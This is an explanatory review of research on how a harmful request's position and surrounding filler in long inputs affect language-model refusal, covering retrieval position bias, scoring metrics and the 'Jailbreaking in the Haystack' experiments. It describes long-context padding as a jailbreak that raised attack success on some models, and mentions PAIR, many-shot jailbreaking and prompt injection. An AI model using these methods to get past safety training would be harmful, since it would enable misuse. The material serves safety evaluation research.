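# Position of a Harmful Request in a Long Input and Its Effect on Refusal

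## What is varied and what is measured

Companies train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or building a weapon. Tests of this training have mostly used short prompts that contain little besides the request. But current models accept inputs as long as several books, so the same request can appear at the start, middle or end of much harmless text. Several research groups have studied whether its position changes how often a model refuses. Refusal might follow the "lost in the middle" pattern seen in retrieval tests, in which models use information in the middle of an input less well than information at either end. It might instead depend on how close the request is to the reply, or position might hardly matter. The experiments differ in how they arrange the input and how they score the reply, and both choices affect how the results can be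 interpreted.

### Tokens, context windows and chat templates

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, 20,000 tokens come to roughly 15,000 words. The model writes its reply one token at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) describe how these windows grew from 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 2 million in Grok 4 Fast. They tested Grok 4 Fast and three other models, which had windows of between 128,000 and 1 million tokens.

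Before a user's message reaches the model, the chat software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) print the templates of three open models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In Llama 2, a short marker closes the user's instruction and the reply starts right after it. In Llama 3, an end-of-turn marker follows the instruction, and then a header opens the assistant's turn. Qwen2's template is similar. A few template tokens therefore always separate the last word of the input from the first word of the reply.

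Those few tokens have a large effect on refusal. When Zhao and colleagues removed them from prompts drawn from AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 short harmful requests, the share of requests refused fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 (7B), from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 (8B) and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 (7B). The wording of the requests stayed the same, so refusal depends on more than their content. But removing the template also puts the prompt in an unfamiliar format, so the drop does not isolate the effect of having something between the request and the reply.

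### How models learn to refuse

Refusal comes from fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples after the model has learned from general text. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that human raters prefer, and direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Developers combine these with safety datasets and red teaming, the search for prompts that draw out harmful replies. The resulting model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

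Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that position matters because safety training typically pairs a harmful request with an immediate refusal, so a request followed by thousands of tokens is unlike anything in that training. Hadeliya and colleagues likewise suspect that training concentrates on short sequences. Neither group measured the length or layout of training data, so both explanations are hypotheses. The public test sets fit the description. In HarmBench, for instance, half of the 400 text items are self-contained requests with no accompanying passage, and only 100 come with a context to which the request refers.

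### What moves with the request

Suppose an experimenter surrounds one request with 20,000 tokens of filler, meaning harmless text that serves only to make the input long. (Papers also call it padding, haystack or context.) The request position is the place of the request in the input as a fraction, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The distance to the answer is the number of tokens between the end of the request and the first token of the reply. Leaving aside the handful of template tokens, the three standard placements look like this:

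| Request position | Filler before the request | Filler after it | Distance to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 (middle) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 (end) | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

With F tokens of filler and a request at position p, the distance between the request and the reply is (1 − p) × F tokens. When F is fixed, position determines distance, so results from a single input length cannot separate their effects. For example, if a model refuses less often when the request comes before 20,000 tokens of filler, the cause may be that the request came first or that it was 20,000 tokens away from the reply.

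Changing the length of the filler lets position and distance to the answer vary separately. A request at the start of 10,000 tokens is as far from the answer as a request in the middle of 20,000, but its position is different. A request at the end has distance 0 whether 20,000 or 100,000 tokens precede it, so distance cannot explain a change in refusal between those two inputs. They differ in total length and in the request's absolute position, counted in tokens from the start of the input.

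Moving a request from the start of the input to the end shortens its distance from the reply, and can also change how the model processes the request itself. In the transformer design that these models share, the processing of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. When the request comes first, the model's internal state at the words of the request is therefore the same as it would be with no filler, and the filler can only affect later processing, including the reply. When the request comes last, the 20,000 tokens of filler before it can affect how the model processes every word of it.

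Wording is a smaller confound. An instruction attached to a long text usually needs a phrase linking the two, and in Shah and colleagues' position test this phrase changes with the placement of the request. It refers to the text below when the request is at the front, to the text above when it is at the end, and to both when it is in the middle. The middle placement also splits the filler in two. Studies use different kinds of filler as well. Shah and colleagues had a model write passages on the topic of the request, while Hadeliya and colleagues compared random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on the topic and descriptions of other tasks.

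An agent is a model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a search engine or an email program. The results of each call enter the context window after the original request, so the distance between the request and the model's next output grows as the agent works, even if the experimenter added no filler after the request.

### Three layouts

Experiments on harmful content in a long context use at least three arrangements, and a finding from one does not necessarily apply to another.

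In the simplest layout, the harmful request is the user's own instruction and the rest of the input is filler. Shah and colleagues move the request through the filler, while Hadeliya and colleagues place the filler either before or after an agent's task. A model that overlooks the request has no other instruction to carry out and may comment on the filler instead.

A different layout puts the request inside a document and ends the input with a final query, which is a separate, harmless-looking instruction to act on the document. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) insert material at random places in the text of old books, up to 64,000 tokens in all, and end every input with the same neutral query. In one condition, the inserted material is the harmful request word for word. In the others, it is two to four fragments, none of which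 states the complete request. Moving the material changes its distance from the query, but the query is always the last instruction before the reply. The model also has to connect the query with the inserted material before there is anything to refuse.

In the third layout, which can look identical on the page, a harmless user asks an agent to deal with a web page or an email in which a third party has planted an instruction. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this case, known as prompt injection, from its own, in which the user is malicious. In the document layout of Fu and colleagues, the adversary likewise writes the whole input, including the final query. An agent handles a planted instruction well if it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task, and it need not refuse anything. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) therefore defines attack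 success for such cases as the share of injection attempts in which the agent follows the planted instruction. Position may well affect that share, but this would be an effect on whose instruction the agent obeys, not on whether a model refuses a harmful request from its own user.

### Outcome measures

A model may refuse a harmful request, fulfil it, or do neither because it misunderstands the request, summarizes the filler, gives a vague half-answer or breaks off. Replies that do neither are more likely with long inputs, and the common measures differ in how they count them.

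The refusal rate is the share of replies that decline the request, and the non-refusal rate is one minus that share. Many studies detect refusals by phrase matching, which means searching the reply for stock expressions such as "Sorry, I cannot". Zhao and colleagues do this, as do Shah and colleagues for their non-refusal rate. Other studies ask a second language model to judge. Under either method, a confused reply without an apology counts as a non-refusal, just as full compliance does. The opposite error, counting a reply as a safety refusal when it had another cause, also occurs. Hadeliya and colleagues saw some models refuse more often on very long inputs and thought that something other than safety training might have triggered the refusals.

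The attack success rate is the share of replies that an evaluator judges to fulfil the harmful request. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a behaviour y and N test prompts x₁ … x_N, as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's reply and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. A confused reply gets 0 and so lands on the safe side. That holds only if c looks at content. Some studies define success as the absence of refusal phrases, and their attack success rate is then a non-refusal rate under another name.

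Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the two measures can differ. They translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and gave them to three models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, but 2.7% by a language-model judge that scored whether replies were specific and convincing. Of one model's 50 final replies, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

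Fu and colleagues measure the safety ratio, which is the share of replies that do not completely fulfil the request. A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 5, and every score below 5 counts as safe. A score of 1 is a refusal, 2 is a warning or generalities, 3 is related content without precautions, and 4 is explicitly prohibited material that does not directly fulfil what the user wanted. The measure therefore groups refusals with misunderstandings and partly harmful answers. Three judge models agreed closely on the scores (Cohen's κ above 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this does not show where the cutoff should be. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses the same scoring protocol but counts scores of 3 and above as harmful.

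The usual measure for agents is the harm score of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Each task has a rubric with checks such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, and a run scores between 0 and 1 depending on how many checks it passes. An agent can score low because it refuses or because it loses track of the task. To separate the two, the benchmark includes harmless versions of its tasks, where low scores indicate a general loss of ability, and uses a separate judge to detect refusals. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), that judge marks a run as refused if a refusal appears at any point, even after several tool calls. A run can therefore count as a refusal and still have a harm score above 0.

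| Measure | Confused reply | Incomplete harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, non-refusal rate | Not safe (no refusal) | Not safe |
| Attack success rate, by phrase matching | Not safe | Not safe |
| Attack success rate, by content | Safe | Depends on the evaluator and cutoff |
| Safety ratio | Safe | Safe |
| Harm score | At or near 0, so safe | Partial credit |

The choice of measure can change which position appears safer, even for the same replies. In a hypothetical example, a model given 100 harmful requests at the start of a long input refuses 40, fulfils 50 and misunderstands 10. Given the same requests in the middle, it refuses 20, fulfils 20 and misunderstands 60. The refusal rate falls from 40% to 20%, so the middle appears more dangerous. However, the attack success rate also falls, from 50% to 20%, and the safety ratio rises from 50% to 80%, so by those measures the middle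 is safer.

The measured attack success rate depends on the choice of evaluator, even among evaluators that try to judge content. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight evaluators, one of them a phrase matcher, on the same 1,040 replies from two models. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. On one 1–5 scale, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave 4.6%, and counting only 5 gave 1.3%. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point. The evaluators disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 replies, but disagreement was much more common among those the annotator had labelled as successes, at 39 of 48.

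Using one evaluator throughout a study avoids only part of this problem. The same bias applies at every position, but if the evaluator misjudges confused replies and these are more common at one position, it will make more errors there, which will look like an effect of position. The number of attempts at each position also has to be equal. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a 1% chance of success per attempt, 90 independent attempts bring the chance of at least one success to about 60%.

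## Where models lose information in long inputs, and what that predicts for refusal

The "lost in the middle" pattern comes from retrieval tests, in which a model must find and use a fact in the input. Those tests contained no harmful requests, but they are relevant to refusal because a model can only refuse a request it has detected. Their results have changed as models have improved.

### The original experiments

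*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models mainly on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a paragraph of Wikipedia answers. Each model received 10, 20 or 30 short passages followed by a question. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were distractors, the most relevant passages a search system found that did not contain it. The researchers changed only the position of the answer passage, so a model that used its whole input equally well would have scored the same at every position.

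With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, the models answered these shares of the questions correctly:

| Place of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B (16K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 75.8% | 59.9% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
| Passage 5 | 57.2% | 55.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Passage 10 | 53.8% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| Passage 15 | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
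| Passage 20 | 63.2% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the answer passage moved from first place to tenth. With the answer in tenth or fifteenth place, it did slightly worse than the 56.1% it scored from memory with no passages. It scored 88.3% when given only the answer passage. The U-shape differed between models even in the original data. Accuracy varied by less than 5 points across positions for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, while LongChat-13B's fell from the start and barely recovered.

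Search results usually come ranked, so a model might favor the first passages for that reason. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. The curve remained, though accuracy was slightly lower when the useful passage came first. The curve also appeared in MPT-30B before instruction training, so instruction training cannot be the only cause. The pattern did vary with model size. The smallest Llama-2 model (7B) did best with information near the end and had almost no advantage at the start, while the 13B and 70B versions had an advantage at both ends.

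A simpler test used almost no natural language. The model received a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) fell to 45.6% at its worst position. When the researchers gave the identifier to look up both before and after the list, every model became nearly perfect, but the same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia questions. Position could also change the kind of reply a model gave. With 140 pairs and the right one at the start, LongChat-13B tended to write code to look up the answer instead of giving it.

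In all these tests, the question came at the end and specified what the model should look for. This resembles inputs where a final query follows a document containing a harmful request. It is less like inputs where the harmful request is itself the user's instruction, because no later question refers to it.

### Whether current models still do this

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage design with eight newer models, using 500 questions in each of four languages. Most still had a U-shaped curve, but a shallow one. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 2.1 and 3.5 points for the other seven, which included DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. In Arabic, both DeepSeek models had gaps of more than 6 points.

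Part of the improvement over GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random, whereas Liu and colleagues used the most misleading passages a search system could find. The remaining gaps are also close to what chance could produce. A score of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so the best and worst of five scores would differ even if position had no effect. Reusing the same questions at every position reduces this noise, and the similar shape in most of the models suggests that position has some real effect.

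Li and colleagues found flatter curves for models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without this reasoning. Among the questions on which reasoning helped, the version without it had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38.4% of cases and had missed the most relevant passage in 27.7%. Reasoning may also shorten the distance between a request and the answer, since a model can restate a distant request in its reasoning.

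Current models can still favor some positions over others on other tasks, even when the gaps in question answering are small. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models chose promising materials from a long list. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked mostly from near the beginning and took almost nothing after the first 100 entries. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual long-context benchmark, accuracy was lowest in the middle when models had to supply a missing word or paragraph. When they had to supply a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, which the study attributes to shallow cues in the surrounding text.

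The 20-passage test uses only a few thousand tokens, far fewer than the inputs in most refusal experiments. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) also varied input length in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They placed a short text at the start, middle or end of irrelevant material and filled 6% to 100% of the context window. The six open models they tested had windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They measured primacy as accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency as accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. Accuracy follows a U-shape when both differences are positive.

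The models showed the U-shape when the input filled up to about half the context window. Beyond that, accuracy for information at the start fell to the level of the middle or lower, while accuracy for information at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best with information at the end and worst with information at the start. Veseli and colleagues call this a distance-based bias. In the earlier benchmark *HELMET* (2024), models given up to 128,000 tokens also generally did best with the most recent text, and often did better with the middle than with the start.

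The same number of tokens can therefore have different effects in different models. A filler of 20,000 tokens occupies about 16% of a 128,000-token window, where these results predict a U-shape, but over 60% of a 32,000-token window, where they predict an advantage only for the end. Veseli and colleagues did not test a model with a million-token window, so it is unknown whether the change also comes at the halfway point of a window that large. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) cites near-perfect retrieval of a single fact by Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 even at maximum length, but warns that accuracy can fall again when a model must find several facts.

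### Why position matters inside a transformer

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces position effects to two parts of the model's design that work against each other. A transformer processes its input in a stack of layers. Each layer replaces a token's representation (the list of numbers that stands for it inside the model) with a weighted average of several tokens' representations, after a learned transformation. The weights, called attention weights, add up to 1 for each token. The causal mask lets a token give weight only to itself and to earlier tokens.

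Let A⁽ᵗ⁾ be the table of weights in layer t, where row i and column j hold the weight that token i gives to token j. Multiplying the tables of all layers up to t gives the share of the original token j in the representation of token i:

share of j in i = (A⁽ᵗ⁾ × … × A⁽⁰⁾)ᵢⱼ.

A small example shows what the mask does to these shares. Take three tokens, each of which divides its attention evenly among the tokens it can attend to. After one layer, the third token is an even mix of all three. In the second layer it averages them again, but the second token's representation is now half first token, while the first token's representation contains only itself. The first token's share in the third is therefore

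1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 11/18,

or 61%. The second token has 28%, and the third keeps 11% of itself. After another layer the shares are 79%, 18% and 4%. The first token gains because it reaches later tokens directly and also through every token in between.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under the causal mask alone, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. The share of any later token j is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ for some constants C and ε between 0 and 1. This bound shrinks faster for tokens further from the start. The proof covers a simplified network that lacks the connections real transformers use to carry each token's representation forward unchanged. In a chat model, the first token normally belongs to the template, so a request at the start of the user's message would gain only from being early, not from being first.

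Position encodings, which give the model information about word order, have the opposite effect, reducing attention to distant tokens. The decay mask, one such encoding, subtracts an amount m from the raw attention score for every token of distance. Because the model turns scores into weights with an exponential function, the weight within a layer falls roughly as e^(−mx) at distance x. Rotary encoding rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle proportional to its position. For the slowest-rotating components, this produces a much gentler decay, roughly e^(−cθ²x²), where θ is the rotation angle per token and c is a constant. With a typical θ of 1/10,000, the exponent is only −0.01c at a distance of 1,000 tokens and reaches −c at 10,000. At that θ, the result applies only to inputs of up to about 31,000 tokens.

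When both mechanisms operate over many layers, an earlier token loses weight in each layer but has more routes by which to reach a later one. For the decay mask, its share at distance x is, up to constant factors,

C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx).

The binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) counts the routes, and the exponential is the loss over distance. The product is largest at about

x* = t/(eᵐ − 1).

With t = 32 layers and m = 0.01, for example, the peak is about 3,200 tokens back. Raising m to 0.1 moves it to about 300 tokens back, which shifts influence toward recent text. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance to the peak, which shifts influence toward earlier text. If that distance, x*, is greater than the length of the input, influence rises all the way back to the start.

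This formula has a single peak, so it does not alone produce a U-shape. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the U-shape came from the training data. They trained small attention-only networks to find which of eight earlier items matched a given item and return its label. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly, and both kinds of position encoding reduced that tendency. A U-shape appeared only when the match was always first or last in training and the network had position encodings. Without encodings, the causal mask let the network learn to favour the first position but not the last.

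Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, also attribute the curve to training. In their experiments, tasks requiring recall from far back produced primacy, tasks weighted towards recent items produced recency, and training on both produced the U-shape. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) instead calls the curve a structural inevitability of deep transformers. It derives the shape from the architecture and shows that the shape persists through the first 100 training steps, but these are a tiny part of training a large model. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through extra training on long texts. At first the model had most trouble with facts located 30% to 80% of the way through, but further training greatly reduced the difficulty. The architecture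 may therefore make the middle harder to learn, but it does not determine how well a finished model uses it.

Models without a causal mask partly test the theory that the mask causes primacy. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, in which every token can attend to tokens on both sides. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) reports that it answered perfectly at all positions in inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. From 8,000 tokens on, it did better with text near the reply and had no advantage at the start, which is consistent with the theory. But Liu and colleagues had found U-shaped curves in two models whose encoders also attend in both directions, once inputs exceeded their training length, so an advantage at the start does not require a causal mask on the input.

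### From facts to requests

A harmful request is an instruction, and the evidence on instructions differs somewhat from the evidence on facts. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a standing rule applies all the time, whereas a retrieved fact answers one question. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), models received lists of up to ten instructions and generally followed those in the middle at least as often as the first or last. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) put identical instructions in the system prompt, in the user's message, in a tool description or in several places at once. Compliance ranged from 26% for the tool description to 65% for repeated instructions, but the content of the instruction explained four times as much of the variation as its placement. The effect of placement also combines position with authority, because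 a system prompt and a tool description differ in both.

Distance from an instruction may matter more as a reply gets longer. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) gave models a list of rules at the start of the prompt and found that they followed the rules less well as the reply went on. It suggests that the growing distance from the rules may be one reason.

In all these experiments, a lapse means that the model fails to do what it is asked. A model that misses a harmful request in this way neither refuses it nor carries it out.

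### Registering, complying and delivering

We can separate these consequences by dividing the model's response into three steps. Let r be the probability that the model registers the request, meaning that it treats the words as something to act on or decline. Let c be the probability that it complies with a request it has registered, and k the probability that it can deliver a full answer once it complies. A model that registers the request but misses the harm in it has still passed the first step, but its c is higher.

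A harmful completion requires all three steps, so its probability is r × c × k. A refusal requires the model to register the request and then not comply, which has probability r × (1 − c). The remaining replies do neither, because the model missed the request or tried to fulfil it and failed:

- refusal = r(1 − c)
- harmful completion = rck
- neither = (1 − r) + rc(1 − k)

The three probabilities add up to 1. The formulas do not require the steps to be independent, because c and k are each conditional on the step before. They assume that a model never refuses a request it has not registered. A refusal triggered by the length of the input alone would violate that assumption.

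If position changes only r, refusals and harmful completions rise and fall together. Their ratio stays the same, because r cancels:

completions ÷ refusals = ck/(1 − c).

A change in c moves completions and refusals in opposite directions, because each additional case of compliance is one fewer refusal. A change in k affects completions but not refusals.

Veseli and colleagues applied a similar argument to harmless tasks. They paired each reasoning question with a retrieval question about one of the facts it required. One text states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Across the six models, reasoning accuracy was 72% to 82% when the retrieval answer was right and 35% to 52% when it was wrong. Among cases where the retrieval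 answer was right, reasoning accuracy varied much less with position, and hardly at all for Mistral-Small-24B. Most of the position effect therefore seems to come from difficulty finding the information. However, this is a correlation, and a text that was hard for some other reason could have made both answers wrong.

### Four predictions for refusal

The research on retrieval suggests at least four patterns for a harmful request moved through a filler of fixed length.

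**If the retrieval pattern carries over**, models will register requests in the middle less often and perhaps deliver less well on them, while c stays the same. Refusals and harmful completions will both be less common for requests in the middle, and more replies will neither refuse nor carry out the request. The common worry that the middle is a good place to hide a harmful request assumes that c rises there, because the model still finds the task but overlooks the harm. Retrieval tests do not measure c.

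**Refusal weakens with distance to the answer.** The model detects the request at every position, but c is highest when the most text separates the request from the reply. As the request moves from the start of the input to the end, refusals increase and harmful completions decrease. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that safety training pairs requests with immediate refusals, which would produce this pattern.

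**Early requests are noticed and refused most often.** In this case, registration (r) is highest and compliance (c) is lowest when the request is at the start. The causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the reply, and it prevents later filler from affecting how a request at the very start is processed. Refusals fall as the request moves towards the end. Harmful completions rise if c grows by a larger factor than r shrinks. For example, if r drops from 0.95 to 0.85 while c doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the rate of harmful completions (rc) rises from about 0.29 to 0.51.

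**If position hardly matters**, all three probabilities stay nearly constant. Li and colleagues found only small gaps in current models, and Fu and colleagues found no pronounced dip in the safety ratio in the middle. Both findings support this view.

| Prediction | Refusals at start / middle / end | Harmful completions at start / middle / end |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval pattern | High / low / high | High / low / high |
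| Distance to the answer | Low / medium / high | High / medium / low |
| Early advantage | High / medium / low | Low / medium / high, if most late requests are still registered |
| No effect | Same at all three | Same at all three |

The refusal rate alone cannot always distinguish these predictions. When the input fills most of the context window, retrieval improves towards the end instead of following a U-shape. If refusal follows the same pattern, refusals increase from start to end, as they also would if distance from the end of the input weakened refusal. The completion rate distinguishes the two explanations, because completions also increase towards the end if the model detects late requests more often, but decrease if it judges them more strictly.

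Another test is to change the length of the filler. If only distance from the end of the input matters, the model should refuse as often when the request is at the start of 10,000 tokens as when it is in the middle of 20,000. If early requests have an advantage, the model should refuse more often when the request is at the start.

### An invented example

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the model often misses requests in the middle and refuses most readily at the end:

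| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers the request (r) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Complies once registered (c) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Delivers once it complies (k) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Refusal, r(1 − c) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Non-refusal, 1 − r(1 − c) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Harmful completion, rck | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

Harmful requests in the middle of the input get the fewest refusals and lead to the least harm, though only slightly less than requests at the end. Measurements on the open model Qwen2.5 show a similar pattern. In the example, requests at the start produce twice as many harmful completions as requests in the middle, even though they get more refusals.

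The completion rate is nearly the same in the middle as at the end, but for different reasons. At the end, the model usually refuses. In the middle, it misses 40% of the requests, complies with the same share of the rest as at the start, and fails at some of those it attempts. Better long-context abilities would remove this protection. If r and k in the middle rose to their values at the start and c stayed at 0.60, the completion rate would double to 0.51, even though refusals would also rise from 0.24 to 0.38.

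Refusals and harmful completions are two measurements, which is not enough to determine three unknowns. A harmless version of each request, equally long and difficult and placed at the same position, can supply the third. If the model never refuses the harmless version, it completes a share b = r × k. The three probabilities then follow:

- c = harmful completion ÷ b
- r = refusal ÷ (1 − c)
- k = b ÷ r

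For the middle position in the example, b is 0.42. Dividing the unrounded completion rate of 0.252 by 0.42 gives c = 0.60, and the refusal rate of 0.24 then gives r = 0.60 and k = 0.70.

AgentHarm already includes harmless versions of its tasks, so the calculation is possible in principle at any position where experimenters run both versions. The calculation assumes that the model detects and completes both versions equally well. Alarming words could make a harmful request easier to detect than the harmless version, and a model might comply mostly with the harmful requests that are easiest to complete. Either would bias the estimates, and if the bias varied with position, it could look like a change in the model's tendency to comply.

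## Experiments that move an openly stated request

The simplest way to test the effect of position is to state a harmful request openly and move it through harmless text. Shah and colleagues did this with 80 requests and about 20,000 tokens of filler on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models gave harmful answers most often when the request came first. The models differed when the request was in the middle. Qwen2.5 refused least often there, but also gave the fewest harmful answers.

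### How the test worked

The requests came from HarmBench and covered cybercrime, misinformation, copyright violation and other misuse. For each one, a program picked up to five keywords, taking nouns first and then adjectives and verbs. It asked a language model for educational or encyclopedic passages about those keywords and added passages until the filler reached the intended length. Because the program used only eight prompts, 20,000 tokens of this filler are probably more repetitive than a real document of that length.

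Shah and colleagues wanted filler that stayed on the subject of the request but did not contain the answer. The only filter they describe removes passages that break off or have malformed sentences, so it is unclear how they kept answers out. Useful details in the filler would make a request easier to fulfil. Because the filler was present wherever the request was placed, this is a bigger problem for comparing short inputs with long ones than for comparing requests at the start with requests at the end.

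The researchers measured the non-refusal rate by checking the opening of each reply against a list of stock refusal phrases, and the attack success rate with a trained classifier. The difference between the two rates is roughly the share of replies that neither opened with a listed phrase nor did what the user asked.

### Results by position

Shah and colleagues plot the two rates against position and describe the curves in words, without giving percentages:

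| Model | Attack success rate | Non-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Falls steadily from start to end | Falls steadily from start to end |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Highest at the start, lower at the end, lowest in the middle | Highest in the middle, lower at the start and the end |

For Qwen2.5, "the middle" means positions of about 0.25 to 0.5. Its non-refusal rate was also lower at the end than at the start.

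Llama refused more requests, and fulfilled fewer, as they moved closer to the reply. If moving the requests had only made them easier to find, Llama would have both refused more and fulfilled more. The most natural reading is that Llama was more likely to refuse a request it had found when that request came right before the reply. This matches the prediction that refusal weakens with distance from the reply. However, the test used a single filler length, so a request's distance from the reply and its position in the input changed together, and either could explain the result.

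Qwen2.5 refused least often when the request was in the middle, but attack success was also lowest there, so the share of replies that neither refused nor fulfilled the request must have been largest there. Shah and colleagues compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack. In their account, the model overlooked the request, so it neither refused it nor carried it out. Harmful answers followed the retrieval pattern in being least common in the middle, but Qwen2.5, like Llama, refused more often and complied less often at the end than at the start.

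The two rates do not prove that Qwen2.5 overlooked the requests. It may have recognized them and responded with general, harmless information on the subject, without an apology or an explicit refusal. The phrase list would count such a reply as a non-refusal, and the classifier would count it as a failed attack. These replies might be common here because the filler was harmless information on the same subject. Reading the replies would help distinguish evasion from oversight, and so would placing harmless requests in the middle. If Qwen2.5 completed those as often in the middle as at the ends, oversight would be an unlikely explanation.

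### The separate test of length

Shah and colleagues also tested how the amount of filler affects attack success, in an experiment that covered two more models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They kept the request at the start, so the experiment did not test position, but it shows how large the effect of filler can be.

| Model | Attack success without filler | With long filler | Change (points) | Standard error of the change (points) |
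|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | +35.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | +18.8 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | +6 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 58% | 54.5% | −3.5 | 7.8 |

The standard errors in the last column assume one reply per request and treat the two sets of 80 replies as independent samples. Under these assumptions, the increase for Llama is far too large to be due to chance, and the increase for Qwen2.5 is probably real. The changes for Gemini and Mistral could both be noise.

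Comparing the same requests with and without filler makes the test more sensitive, but the result for Gemini is still weak. Its increase is about five of the 80 requests. Even if no request changed in the other direction, five changes would all go the same way by chance about once in 16 times.

Mistral refused less often as the filler grew, but the attack success rate did not rise. Shah and colleagues conclude that long inputs made Mistral less able to complete the tasks, yet they list it in their abstract among the models on which their method significantly increases attack success. They also point out that their method beat two other attacks on Mistral. PAIR, which has a language model (here the target model itself) rewrite the prompt repeatedly, succeeded 41.3% of the time. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of answered harmful questions, succeeded 12.5% of the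 time. But the plain request succeeded 58% of the time, more often than any of the three attacks.

With the request at the very start, Llama's attack success rose as the filler after it grew. The request's fractional position is 0 whether 1,000 or 20,000 tokens follow, so fractional position is not all that matters.

Length alone cannot explain the results either. Total length stayed nearly constant in the position test, yet Llama gave fewer harmful answers when the filler came before the request. Shah and colleagues also found that random web-page code affected Llama much less than filler on the subject of the request, although this comparison is imperfect because code and prose also differ in format. The content and placement of the filler therefore mattered more than its amount, but Shah and colleagues call context length itself "a primary driver of safety degradation".

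Filler also reduces the request's share of the input. Shah and colleagues assume that a typical HarmBench request is 100 tokens long, which is about half a percent of an input with 20,000 tokens of filler. *LongGuard* (2026), which tests safety classifiers on long texts, separates this dilution from length by repeating an unsafe passage until it fills the whole input. A similar control for chat models would show whether Llama's refusals weaken because the request is far from the reply or because it is a tiny part of the input.

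### Changes in wording

The sentence linking the request to the filler also changed with position. When the request was in the middle, that sentence ended in a comma, so the request ran straight into the second half of the filler. This may make the request look less like an instruction and more like part of the surrounding text.

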